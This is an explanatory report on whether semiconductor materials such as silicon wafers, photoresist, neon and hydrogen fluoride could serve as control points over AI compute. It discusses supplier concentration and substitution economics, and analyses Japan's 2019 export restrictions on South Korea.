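# Semiconductor materials as control points over AI computing power

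## Which materials does an AI chip need, and who supplies them?

Semiconductor materials are the wafers, gases, chemicals, coatings and films used to make chips. Some become part of the finished product, but factories use up many others in cleaning, printing or cooling. Chipmakers spent a record US$73.2 billion on materials in 2025, including $45.8 billion to turn wafers into chips and $27.4 billion to package them, according to SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association. Taiwan was the largest buyer at $21.7 billion, followed by China ($15.6 billion) and South Korea ($11.2 billion). A handful of Japanese firms supply most of the world's needs for several materials, and one or two materials each come almost entirely from a single firm.

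AI depends on these materials because the computing power that trains and runs AI models, called compute, comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling, monitoring or allocating that power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for it: large training runs need physical sites that use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them; a state can withhold chips; and anyone can count the operations a chip performs. Current controls apply mostly to finished chips and the machines that make them. US restrictions on exports to China, issued in October 2022 and October 2023, set performance thresholds for AI chips and cover chipmaking equipment.

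Proposals for stricter regimes mostly target the same level of the supply chain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, suggests starting with memory, processor chips, packaging and the most advanced chip-printing machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) goes further up the chain and lists silicon wafers among the inputs to restrict. Japan restricted exports of other chip materials in 2019, and China has done so since 2023, but both acted in trade and diplomatic disputes rather than to govern AI. Whether such restrictions could work for that purpose is an open question.

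### The wafer

Take an AI accelerator, the kind of processor that does the heavy arithmetic in a data centre. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, manufactures them. When heise online's *Chip manufacturing* covered TSMC's results for 2025, Nvidia was still using a process called N4 for its accelerators, a refinement of TSMC's 5-nanometre generation. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.)

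*Purer than pure* (Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how quartz becomes the silicon wafers used to make AI accelerators. Smelters turn the quartz into silicon metal that is 98 to 99 percent pure. A chemical reactor converts the metal into polysilicon, which is far purer. Crystal growers melt the polysilicon, pull a single large crystal from it, and slice the crystal into thin discs called wafers, which are 300 millimetres across for advanced chips.

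Engineers count purity in nines. Five nines is 99.999 percent, which leaves ten foreign atoms in every million. Polysilicon has nine nines, or one foreign atom in a billion. The single crystal has eleven or more, which leaves at most ten foreign atoms in a trillion. Chips need such high purity because a stray atom or particle does more harm as the features around it shrink.

Fewer companies can produce silicon at each higher level of purity. China makes more than 90 percent of the world's polysilicon, most of which goes into solar panels, but has almost no share of single-crystal wafers. Roussilhe and colleagues count only about 35 factories worldwide that can make these wafers, and two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, hold more than half the market.

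### Printing the circuit

The wafer then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. The fab builds the circuit in layers, repeating much the same steps for each one.

The fab usually begins a loop by depositing a film. It puts the wafer in a chamber and lets in a deposition gas, such as silane (silicon and hydrogen) or tungsten hexafluoride, which reacts and leaves a thin solid layer on the surface. A machine then drips photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that will take the pattern, onto the film and spins the wafer fast to spread the liquid evenly. A typical photoresist contains a polymer, a solvent and a compound that releases acid under light. The acid cuts the polymer's bonds where light lands, and a developer then washes those areas away.

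The pattern comes from a mask, a plate that carries the design of one layer. A lithography machine shines light by way of the mask onto the resist, and the light sets a limit on how fine the pattern can be. The Mizuho Bank analyst 村重 (2023), in *最先端フォトレジストの動向*, a study of advanced resists, gives the standard formula:

R = k₁ × λ / NA

R is the smallest detail the machine can resolve, λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ stands for everything else in the process. Chipmakers have mostly made R smaller by shortening λ. They began with 436-nanometre light, reached 193 nanometres with later deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, and since 2019 have also used 13.5-nanometre extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in production. If k₁ is 0.3, the best DUV machines, with an NA of 1.35, resolve about 43 nanometres in one exposure,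 and a standard EUV machine, with an NA of 0.33, resolves about 12. A fab can get finer results out of DUV by splitting one layer over several exposures, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

DUV masks can be made of glass because DUV light passes through it. Nearly all materials, including glass, absorb EUV light, so an EUV mask has to be a mirror. To make one, the mask maker starts with a mask blank, a nearly flawless reflective plate with no pattern yet.

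DUV and EUV lithography machines also need different gases. According to Roussilhe and colleagues, a 193-nanometre DUV laser runs on a mixture that is 90 to 98 percent neon, with a little argon and a trace of a halogen. The argon and halogen produce the light, and the neon acts as a buffer gas. Neon is present in air everywhere, but extracting it is profitable only at very large air-separation plants, such as those that supply oxygen to steelworks. In 2017, about 40 plants worldwide could produce a crude mix of helium and neon, and 18 could purify the neon. EUV machines use ultra-pure hydrogen instead. Making an AI accelerator requires both gases, because fabs reserve EUV for the finest layers and print the coarser ones with DUV.

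Once the resist is patterned, the fab cuts the same pattern into the film below. It makes the finest cuts with plasmas, electrically charged gases that etch straight down. Hydrogen fluoride, as a liquid or a gas, strips silicon oxide and cleans the wafer between steps. For features below 90 nanometres, the industry's chemical grades require test methods that can detect impurities at less than one part per trillion. By comparison, drug makers commonly work in parts per million or per billion.

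Plasma heats the wafer, and uneven heat ruins the cut. So the machine clamps the wafer to a ceramic chuck and feeds helium into the narrow gap between them, because helium carries heat away quickly and reacts with nothing. The Japanese toilet maker Toto is one supplier of these chucks, according to the market-research firm TrendForce. The fab then strips the remaining resist, polishes the surface flat with an abrasive slurry and starts on the next layer. The latest processors have more than 20 layers of metal wiring alone.

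### Packaging

A processor cannot do much AI work without fast memory beside it. Only three companies make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Their fabs also need wafers, resists and gases, so an accelerator depends on most of these materials both for its processor, made in Taiwan, and for its memory, made largely in South Korea. TSMC joins the processor and memory in a process it calls CoWoS. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's survey of concentration along the AI supply chain, puts TSMC's share of this advanced packaging at about 90 percent.

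The assembly sits on a substrate, a small, very dense circuit board that connects the chip to the rest of the server. Build-up film insulates the substrate's copper layers from one another. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, holds more than 95 percent of the market for the type used in processor substrates, according to TrendForce, which cites the newspaper Nikkei. Glass cloth stiffens the substrate's core. AI packages are large and run hot, so to prevent warping, their makers want a grade of cloth that barely expands with heat, often sold as T-glass.

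### Who supplies what

The table follows the order of production, and its figures vary in reliability. The 2025 wafer share and the Mizuho estimate for resists are the best supported. Envisioning's *EUV Photoresist Materials*, a web page that gives no source, credits four Japanese firms with about 91 percent of EUV resist, while jpstock-reports' *Japan's AI Supply Chain*, an online stock report, gives the same four 95 percent. The stock report is also the only source for the figures on mask blanks and glass cloth, which are best read as "nearly all" rather than as measurements. The mask share comes from Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era*. Figures for gases and wet chemicals are harder to establish, partly because a producer's total output reveals little about how much of it reaches chip grade.

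| Material | Function | Leading suppliers | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafer | Base of the chip | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO (Japan); GlobalWafers (Taiwan); Siltronic (Germany); SK Siltron (South Korea) | Top five firms 90%, 2025 (Akimitsu) |
| Deposition gases | Leave thin films on the wafer | Merck (Germany), Air Liquide (France), Entegris (US) | n.a. |
| Photoresist | Takes the printed pattern | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm (Japan) | Japanese firms 73% of all resist by volume, 2022 (村重); about 91% of EUV resist, undated (Envisioning) |
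| EUV mask blank | Mirror plate for the mask | Hoya, AGC (Japan) | 93%, unconfirmed (jpstock-reports) |
| Photomask | Carries one layer's design | Tekscend (Japan); large chipmakers also make their own | Tekscend about 25% at 2 nanometres and below (Digital Today) |
| Neon | Buffer gas in DUV lasers | Purification plants, many at steelworks in China | n.a. |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Etches oxide, cleans wafers | Stella Chemifa, Morita Chemical (Japan); Soulbrain (South Korea) | n.a. |
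| Helium | Cools the wafer | Producers in the United States and Qatar | n.a. |
| Build-up film | Insulates the substrate's wiring | Ajinomoto (Japan) | Over 95% (TrendForce) |
| T-glass cloth | Stiffens the substrate | Nittobo (Japan) | 90–100%, unconfirmed (jpstock-reports) |

Japan is a major supplier of the materials in the table, especially those with complicated recipes. Many countries could extract elements such as neon and helium, but the suppliers are located where a larger industry already produces them as by-products (steelmaking for neon, natural gas for helium).

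### Cheap inputs that can stop a line

These materials cost a chipmaker little relative to its revenue. TSMC's annual report for 2025 sorts its raw materials into five classes: wafers, chemicals, lithographic materials, gases and polishing supplies. Its net procurement that year was NT$105.9 billion, about 2.8 percent of its revenue of NT$3,809 billion. The share of its costs would be higher, because TSMC earns wide margins, but still small. Spending on any single material is smaller still. The Mizuho study puts the whole world market for EUV resist in 2021 at 16.2 billion yen, roughly US$150 million.

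Akimitsu explains why spending little on a material offers so little protection. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ percent. For an input with a share of 0.1 percent, even a doubling in price adds only about 0.1 percent to the product's cost. But a fab can't make up for missing resist with extra helium, and each wafer has to pass through every step in order, so if one material runs out, wafers queue at that step however well stocked the fab is with everything else. For most chip materials, then, losing the supply is a much greater danger than paying more for it.

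TSMC takes this danger seriously. It lists five unnamed suppliers for each class of material and audits them. But each class covers many different products, and a fab can use only those that have passed qualification, the testing a chipmaker does before it lets a new material into production. Some materials are therefore much harder to replace than others.

In January 2019, a faulty batch of photoresist disrupted production at TSMC's Fab 14B in southern Taiwan. A supplier had mishandled a component, which left a foreign polymer in the liquid, and TSMC noticed only when wafers began to yield fewer good chips than normal. The plant's customers included Nvidia and Huawei, according to CDRinfo's *TSMC Says Defective Chemical Disrupted Production For Huawei's and Nvidia's Chips* (2019). TSMC scrapped the affected wafers and told investors to expect about US$550 million less revenue that quarter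 (TSMC, 2019). The Mizuho study puts the 2021 market for 193-nanometre photoresist, the largest segment, at 107.4 billion yen, or a little under US$1 billion. One faulty batch therefore delayed sales worth more than half of a year's global spending on that type.

Most of that revenue was only delayed. TSMC planned to replace the scrapped wafers in the following quarter, and it booked a much smaller loss of NT$3.4 billion, or roughly US$110 million. It could catch up because it could still buy good resist. A fab that loses its only qualified supplier can't make up lost production until it finds and tests another.

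## When does dependence on a material give a supplier power?

A supplier that can stop a fab by withholding a material has bargaining power only until the fab finds another source or learns to do without the material. Political scientists have mostly studied how states gain this power, while economists have mostly studied how quickly buyers find alternatives and tend to think the power is weaker than it looks.

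### Hubs and chokepoints

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, gave the political argument its current form. They observe that the world economy runs on networks, which grow unevenly because newcomers tend to connect to whoever is already well connected. A few members become hubs that nearly everyone else has to go through. One of their two main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, and each bank that joined made it harder for the rest to stay out.

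A state with authority over one of these hubs can use it as a weapon, though nobody built it for that purpose. The state can read the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarizes the idea as exploiting a position in a network for bargaining advantage. The chokepoint effect matters most for chip materials. Here, a chokepoint is an input with so few suppliers that one firm or state can cut buyers off.

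Farrell and Newman argue that a state can cut other countries off from a hub only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give orders. The United States had jurisdiction over much of the internet and used it for surveillance, but lacked the institutions to make its internet companies cut other countries off. When hubs are spread across several countries, the governments have to cooperate. By this test, Japan could act alone on EUV photoresist, which its firms dominate, but would need other governments' help with silicon wafers.

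Some materials fit the theory badly. Farrell and Newman exclude goods that many producers sell on an open market, such as oil. Neon is closer to oil than to SWIFT, although fewer plants can purify it. Even photoresist differs from SWIFT, because a fab can change its resist supplier without asking any other fab, while a bank that leaves SWIFT loses touch with the banks that stay. The supplier's long experience and the time and risk of testing another product make it hard for a fab to switch. A determined buyer can overcome these obstacles, and Farrell and Newman expect targets to try. They note that after the United States moved to cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, Beijing seems to have rethought its whole reliance on foreign chipmakers.

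### The German gas test

When a supplier cuts off an input, buyers can substitute by finding another supplier, another material or a process that uses less. Economists use a number called an elasticity to measure how easily buyers can substitute, and they expect it to rise over time. A glassmaker can't switch a furnace from gas to fuel oil overnight, but can within months. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) uses tariff changes to estimate how quickly trade adjusts. When a tariff makes a foreign good 1 percent more expensive, imports of it fall by about 0.76 percent at first and by about 2 percent in the long run, which takes seven to ten years to reach. Buyers who are cut off may adjust faster, because they have much more reason to hurry than buyers facing a modest price rise.

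Germany went through the harsher version in 2022. It was buying about 55 percent of its gas from Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine that February. The head of BASF, the chemicals company, warned that going without Russian gas would "destroy our entire economy". Studies funded by trade unions and business groups put the possible loss at 6 to 12 percent of national output. *What if?*, a March paper by Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, put it at 0.5 to 3 percent.

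Two members of that team went back over the forecast in Moll, Schularick and Zachmann's *The Power of Substitution* (2023). The simplest version of the argument is a formula for the output of an economy:

Y = [α^(1/σ) × G^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, G is gas and X is all other inputs, such as labour and machines. α is the weight of gas in production, roughly its share of spending, which was about 1 percent in Germany. σ is the elasticity of substitution between gas and the other inputs. If σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so losing 20 percent of the gas reduces output by 20 percent, however little the gas cost. If σ is 0.05, which is still very low, the same shortage reduces output by only 2.7 percent. If σ is 1, output falls by 0.2 percent.

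That result holds only for moderate shortages. If 60 percent of the gas is lost, output falls by about half in the same formula, with σ still at 0.05. The loss of output therefore depends heavily on how much of the shortfall other suppliers can cover before buyers have to economise.

Germany replaced much of the Russian gas it lost in 2022 with imports from elsewhere. Russia cut flows through its main pipeline to Germany to 40 percent of capacity in June 2022, then to 20 percent, and stopped them at the end of August. From July to the following March, the lost Russian gas equaled 41 percent of Germany's earlier consumption. Extra imports from Norway, the United States and other countries equaled 33 percent of that consumption, and Germans used about 20 percent less gas, which left some for storage. Economic output fell 0.4 percent in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Chemicals,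 glass and other energy-intensive industries cut production by up to a fifth, but the rest of industry barely shrank. BASF moved production of ammonia, which takes a lot of gas, to its plants abroad and imported the ammonia.

Geerolf (2022), in *The “Baqaee-Farhi approach” and a russian gas embargo*, called the economists' early estimates scientifically problematic and strongly biased towards small losses. The economist James Hamilton, in a comment published with the paper by Moll and colleagues, largely agreed with Moll's group but pointed out that the simple formula assumes labour and capital stay fully employed, which rules out a recession. Hamilton also thought the biggest reason for the mild outcome was that Germany re-exported much less gas and its neighbours shared the shortage. Nobody can observe how Germany would have fared had it kept its Russian gas, so the episode is better evidence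 against the 12 percent forecasts than for any exact figure below 3 percent.

How much of this carries over to chips? Less than the headline suggests, by the economists' own reasoning.

Moll and colleagues concede that a single production process may allow almost no substitution, but argue that whole economies allow much more, because firms import the finished product or buy from a competitor who needs less gas. A fab is one of those single processes. Norwegian gas can also directly replace Russian gas, whereas a fab has to qualify a new resist before using it. For chips, the equivalent of importing ammonia is buying finished chips made elsewhere. That helps a buyer of common chips, but only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and a country under chip export controls may not be able to buy AI accelerators at all.

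### What decides how long it lasts

Stocks let buyers continue production unchanged for a time after a supply cut. Germany's gas stores, when full, hold about a quarter of the country's annual consumption, and chipmakers relied on stocks of neon in a similar way. A supplier may anticipate this and keep stocks low. Gazprom, Russia's gas monopoly, controlled Germany's largest gas store in 2021 and kept it almost empty in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

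A buyer also needs other suppliers to have spare capacity. A rival supplier with 40 percent of the market is little help if it has already sold everything it can make. Europe got its extra liquefied gas largely by paying very high prices to outbid other buyers for cargoes.

Buyers can also use less of a material. China restricted exports of rare earths to Japan in 2010, when it produced almost all of the world's supply. In response, glass companies began to recycle the cerium they polished with, and headphone makers, who had used rare earths because they were cheap, stopped using them (Bachmann et al., *Supplement to "What If?"*, 2022). Some researchers doubt that China fully enforced the embargo, so the case may overstate how well buyers can adapt.

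Development and qualification are often the slowest steps in bringing a new chip material into use. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, a leading photoresist maker, said a new resist takes up to two years to develop, the *Taipei Times* reported in August 2019. The company benefits if people believe its rivals are far behind, so the figure may be exaggerated, but a newcomer without its decades of experience might well need longer. Qualification can add to the total, because the chipmaker has to run the new material on its own wafers and check the yield. Fabs don't rush this step because even an existing supplier can deliver a bad batch of resist, as happened to TSMC in 2019.

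Building a plant takes time too. Germany had no terminal for liquefied gas when the war began and opened its first about ten months later, in December 2022. New rare-earth producers took two years to enter the market after China's embargo, even though investors had started those projects long before.

The wait depends on which of these steps the buyer can skip. If a qualified supplier has spare capacity, the fab needs only a delivery. If another firm already makes a suitable product, the fab has to test it. If nobody does, someone has to develop the material, perhaps build a plant, and then pass the tests, though some of this work can overlap. Buyers can also start this work before anyone cuts them off. During the gas debate, in EconPol Europe's *Stopping Russian Energy Imports Could Cost Germany 3 Percent of Annual Economic Output* (2022), Karen Pittel, one of the economists behind the forecast,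 urged Germany to start saving gas and switching to alternatives at once, even if no embargo was imminent.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a fab loses its main supplier of a material. It has 12 weeks of stock, other suppliers can cover 40 percent of its need, and a full replacement will take 40 weeks. The fab draws on its stock for the missing 60 percent, so the stock lasts 12 / 0.6 = 20 weeks. For the remaining 20 weeks it loses 60 percent of its output, or 12 weeks of production in total.

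If the fab's engineers cut the material used per chip by 20 percent from the start, the fab needs 80 percent of the old amount. It still receives 40 percent, so it draws the other 40 percent from stock, which lasts 30 weeks. In the last 10 weeks it gets half of what it needs and loses 5 weeks of production, less than half the loss without the saving.

The general rule, as long as the result is above zero, is:

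weeks lost = [T × (u − a) − S] / u

T is the replacement time in weeks, S is the stock in weeks of normal use, a is the share other suppliers cover, and u is use per chip compared with before. Only one number changes at a time in the table.

| Invented case | Stock lasts | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 20% less material per chip | 30 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 24 weeks of stock | 40 weeks | None |
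| No other supplier | 12 weeks | 28 weeks |
| Replacement takes two years | 20 weeks | About 50 weeks |

Doubling the stock would prevent any loss in a 40-week disruption, but would still leave a loss of about 38 weeks in a two-year one. With no other supplier and a two-year wait, a fab with 12 weeks of stock would lose 92 weeks of production. The financial loss would probably be proportionally smaller than the lost production, because a fab short of material can make its most profitable chips first. Those currently include AI processors and memory, so a shortage might affect phones and cars before AI compute.

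### Threats, delays and bans

A supplier can threaten a cut-off without losing any sales, and the threat works if the buyer believes the damage would be large. German leaders believed this about Russian gas. Their fear of a cut-off was one reason Berlin kept buying the gas, and many observers thought it also softened German support for Ukraine. Moll and colleagues argue that the leaders overestimated the danger. Germany's gas stores were about 65 percent full at the end of the 2022–23 winter, and they calculate that the stores would still have been about 25 percent full if Russian deliveries had stopped in April 2022. Part of the problem was that the government took its advice from companies that had bet on Russian gas.

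Threats also prompt buyers to prepare. Farrell and Newman recount that Russian officials began looking for other ways to pay after Western governments talked of shutting Russia out of SWIFT. After Japan's 2019 restrictions, South Korean chipmakers asked for early shipments of materials that Japan had not restricted.

A licence delay holds up goods without forbidding them. For example, a government may replace a bulk licence, which covers many shipments over years, with individual licences that exporters must seek for each contract. In the hypothetical fab above, a 13-week wait for approval would use up 7.8 weeks of stock without reducing production. But only 4.2 weeks of stock would remain, and an immediate second delay would use that up in seven weeks. The government can also lengthen or shorten the wait as talks go on, approve some buyers while others wait, and describe the delays as paperwork.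 Russia used gas in much this way in 2022, cutting supplies in steps and stopping deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria while offering Germany a new pipeline.

A full ban does the most damage once stocks run out, but it also gives the buyer the strongest reason to replace the supplier. With nothing further to withhold, the supplier can bargain only by offering to resume sales, and that offer becomes less valuable with each alternative the buyer qualifies.

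### What the supplier pays

Lost sales are often the smallest cost of an export restriction for the country as a whole. Sales of EUV resist, for instance, are tiny compared with the chip sales that depend on it. Russia had much more at stake because energy exports pay for a large part of its state budget. Lost sales matter more to the firms, which lose customers because of their government's decision. One source at a Japanese materials supplier expected the 2019 restrictions to hit "like a body blow", according to the *Taipei Times*.

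In the long run, the greater harm to a supplier that cuts off its customers comes from new rivals. A market as small as EUV resist does not normally attract newcomers, because they would spend years on development for little revenue. A cut-off changes that, since chipmakers and governments will then pay for a secure supply. After the 2010 embargo, Japan's government backed a new rare-earth producer with a long-term supply contract, which kept it in business through price swings. A fab that has qualified a second source also has little reason to drop it when the first supplier returns.

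The target can also retaliate. Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's prime minister, promised a response "without limits" if the West cut Russia off from SWIFT. A country that buys chip materials usually sells something the supplier's own industry needs, often the chips themselves. Friendly countries may react too. Farrell and Newman think the United States would lose its hold on financial networks fastest if its allies decided it was abusing that hold and built their own networks, and Drezner has made the same argument. A government that restricts a material has to expect every other customer to wonder whether it could be next.

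## What did Japan's 2019 export restrictions do to South Korea?

On 1 July 2019 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced stricter controls on three materials that South Korean chip and screen makers bought from Japan: hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic used in flexible displays. Chips earned South Korea about 20 percent of its export income (Kim, 2019, *Japan Delays Export of Key Chipmaking Material to South Korea*). Japan withdrew the bulk licences that had let the materials be exported freely, and METI officials then decided how quickly each sale could go ahead, but Japan never banned any of the three.

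### From bulk licences to individual ones

Until July 2019, Japanese exporters could get bulk licences lasting up to three years. From 4 July they needed an individual licence for each export, and METI typically took more than a month to examine an application, according to the accounting firm EY's 2019 briefing *Japan announces stringent licensing procedures for exports to Korea*. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that applications also had to go to METI's central licensing division rather than a regional bureau.

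Japan's cabinet then decided on 2 August to remove South Korea from its list of trusted countries, known as the white list, effective 28 August. South Korea had been the only Asian country on it. Seoul feared that METI would demand individual licences for 159 other key items, but METI did not. CISTEC (2019), a Japanese non-governmental body specialising in export controls, pointed out at the time that exporters of those items could still use some kinds of bulk licence. South Korea took Japan off its own trusted list on 18 September anyway.

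METI issued its first individual licence on 8 August. By the end of the month it had approved two shipments of photoresist and one of hydrogen fluoride (Jin, 2019, *Japan allows first exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea*). South Korean media named Samsung as the buyer of the hydrogen fluoride and dated the application to about 4 July, so the approval took about eight weeks (The Japan Times, 2019).

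Japan made larger concessions in December. On the 20th METI gave one company a bulk licence of up to three years to sell photoresist to one South Korean customer, citing the good record between the two firms. The newspaper Dawn reported that the ministry denied any link to a meeting that the two countries' leaders held a few days later. According to Kwon's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*, METI gave Morita Chemical permission on the 24th to ship high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride, which left Japan on 8 January 2020.

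### Security or retaliation?

METI's announcement of 1 July justified the restrictions by saying that trust between the countries had been badly damaged and that "inappropriate cases" had occurred in the control of exports to South Korea. The ministry would not describe the cases because doing so would reveal the business of individual companies. Politicians from the ruling party gave more detail. Itsunori Onodera, who chaired the party's security research commission, said that, in round numbers, for every 100 units of hydrogen fluoride South Korean companies requested, about 70 seemed to go into production, and Seoul gave no answer about the other 30.

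Japan was concerned because hydrogen fluoride is also a raw material for the nerve agent sarin. CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls* (2019) collects the public evidence for Japan's case. In 2018, South Korean chipmakers sent about 4,000 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride to their own factories in China, while Japan exported some 36,800 tonnes to South Korea. Seoul had permitted the shipments to China, but the Japanese licences had not. South Korean authorities had also detected 156 unauthorised exports of sensitive goods since 2015, 70 of them involving goods related to chemical or biological weapons. South Korean records also showed 39,650 kilograms of hydrogen fluoride returned to Japan as defective, but Japanese records showed 120 kilograms arriving.

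These are real gaps in the tracking of a dangerous chemical, but they support only part of the measure. The 4,000 tonnes went to chip plants that the same companies owned, and only two of the 156 cases involved hydrogen fluoride. CISTEC names no incident with photoresist or polyimide.

South Korea called the measure retaliation. In 2018 its Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate people forced to work for them during the Second World War, when Japan ruled Korea. Japan considered the matter settled by a 1965 treaty. According to the Associated Press (2019), Yoshihide Suga, the chief cabinet secretary, defended the controls on security grounds the day after METI's announcement. He also cited a "lack of trust" because exchanges with South Korea at the G20 summit in Osaka had not produced "satisfactory solutions". Concern about sarin alone would hardly explain why he mentioned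 the summit. Japan's government kept denying that the controls were retaliation, and Takayama, in *An Update of Licensing Policies and Procedures on Export Controls*, a commentary from a Tokyo think tank, argued that the change was not protectionism.

### The WTO case and the settlement

South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 11 September 2019 about Japan's individual licences, but not about its own removal from Japan's white list. It suspended the case that November on condition that normal talks resumed, then revived it in June 2020 because it thought Japan was unwilling to resolve the dispute. The WTO set up a panel of three experts on 29 July. South Korea called the licences a "politically motivated, disguised restriction on trade", the South China Morning Post reported, and complained of unnecessary delays and higher costs.

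CISTEC defended Japan under Article XXI of the WTO's trade rules, which lets a member act as it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security. It also noted that South Korea ran the same kind of licensing system and had just moved Japan to a stricter category. Either argument might have failed, but the WTO panel never ruled on the dispute.

In early March 2023 South Korea proposed that its own companies compensate the victims of forced labour. On 6 March the two trade ministries announced that Seoul would halt the WTO process while they discussed the controls, according to Inquirer's *S.Korea to halt WTO dispute process while discussing Japan’s export curbs*. Tokyo agreed to restore bulk licences on 16 March, during President Yoon Suk Yeol's visit to Japan, and did so on 23 March. South Korea rejoined the trusted list on 21 July. METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue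 Held* (2023) attributes the easing to improvements in South Korea's export-control authority. Those improvements may have been genuine, but the timing of the dispute's start and end fits the South Korean explanation better.

### How dependent was South Korea?

Estimates of South Korea's dependence on Japan before July 2019 differ widely. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023), the most careful study of the episode, uses customs data. It was published by RIETI, a research institute that METI founded. The table gives its figures for 2018 alongside Japan's share of world production, which comes from *Seoul withdraws WTO suit about Japan's export curb* (Lee, 2023).

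| Material | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2018 (Makioka and Zhang) | Japan's share of world production (Lee) |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | About 70% |
| Photoresist | 88% | About 90% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | About 90% |

The two columns measure different things, but even estimates of Japan's share of South Korea's imports disagree. Makioka and Zhang themselves quote an estimate that Japan supplied more than 90 percent of South Korea's imports of two of the three materials, which can't be true of polyimide if Japan's share was 21 percent. A figure of 44 percent for hydrogen fluoride also circulated in 2019, but it covers only the first five months of that year.

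Most of the disagreement comes from customs codes, which group goods into categories much broader than what a fab orders. Under the code for photoresist, South Korea paid an average of about $150 a kilogram for Japanese goods in 2018 and about $5 for Chinese ones. No fab could have replaced the Japanese goods with the Chinese ones. The code that includes fluorinated polyimide also covers many other plastics, and South Korea bought more of these from the United States and China than from Japan. The average price under that code was $7 a kilogram for goods from Japan and $130 for goods from Belgium. Japan's share could well have been above 90 percent if the count had included only the fluorinated grades that screen makers need.

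Hydrogen fluoride is harder to judge because average prices don't show how much of the Japanese supply was of the highest purity. Chinese and Japanese shipments both averaged a little under $2 a kilogram, while small lots from the United States and Germany cost $84 and $216. Japan's share of chip-grade material was probably higher than its overall share of 32 percent, but nobody has published a firm figure for that grade.

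### What the trade statistics show

Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by 84 percent between June and July 2019, according to The Star (2019). A one-month fall could have many causes, such as buyers stocking up in June. Makioka and Zhang studied how much of the change came from the restrictions.

They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected trade with the change in similar trade that the policy left alone. Their data cover Japan's monthly exports by product and destination from January 2017 to May 2021, nearly three million observations. In simplified form, they estimated:

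ln(E) = β₁ × (Korea × hydrogen fluoride × after) + β₂ × (Korea × other two × after) + fixed effects

E is the value of exports of one product to one country in one month, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each bracket equals 1 when everything in it is true and 0 otherwise, so β₁ applies only to hydrogen fluoride exported to South Korea after the restrictions began. The fixed effects are constants that control for other influences. The country-month constants control for shocks such as the pandemic's effect on all South Korean buying, and the product-month constants control for changes in world demand for hydrogen fluoride. The product-country constants account for South Korea always having bought more hydrogen fluoride than most countries.

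Because the equation uses logarithms, a coefficient β corresponds to a percentage change of (e^β − 1) × 100. For hydrogen fluoride, β₁ was −2.111, and e^−2.111 is 0.121, so exports were 12.1 percent of what the comparison predicted, a fall of 87.9 percent. The same conversion gives the other results.

| Japanese exports after the restrictions | Coefficient | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride to South Korea, value | −2.111 | −87.9% |
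| Hydrogen fluoride to South Korea, quantity | −3.685 | −97.5% |
| Hydrogen fluoride to South Korea, price per kilogram | +1.573 | +382% |
| Resist and polyimide to South Korea, value | +0.373 | +45% |
| Hydrogen fluoride to the United States, value | +0.666 | +94.6% |

Japan's exports of photoresist and polyimide to South Korea did not fall. They appeared to rise by 45 percent, but this estimate is unreliable because these exports were already growing faster than the comparison group before the restrictions began in July 2019.

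In the second half of 2019, the quantity of hydrogen fluoride fell by 99.9 percent and its average price rose to about 112 times its earlier level. The average probably rose because the licences shifted exports towards a more expensive product, not because Japanese suppliers raised their prices a hundredfold. By 1 November METI had approved two applications for hydrogen fluoride gas, a costly product that fabs buy in small amounts, but was still examining applications for the liquid, which makes up most of the tonnage. Exports then rose to 794 tonnes in December, 838 times November's figure, according to Kwon's *Japan's Exports of Hydrogen Fluoride to Korea Soared 838 Times*, so November's total must have been just under one tonne. December's total was still only about a quarter of the monthly average for 2018.

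### How far to trust the estimate

Difference-in-differences works only if the affected trade would have moved in step with the comparison trade without the restrictions. The two had already diverged somewhat. Relative to 2017, hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea were about 37 percent above the comparison in 2018 and 7 percent above it in the first half of 2019, so they were already falling relative to it before they dropped to 92 percent below it in the second half. Makioka and Zhang tested whether a hidden trend could explain the drop. The estimated effect on hydrogen fluoride stayed clearly negative even when they allowed a departure from the shared trend nine times as large as the biggest one before the restrictions.

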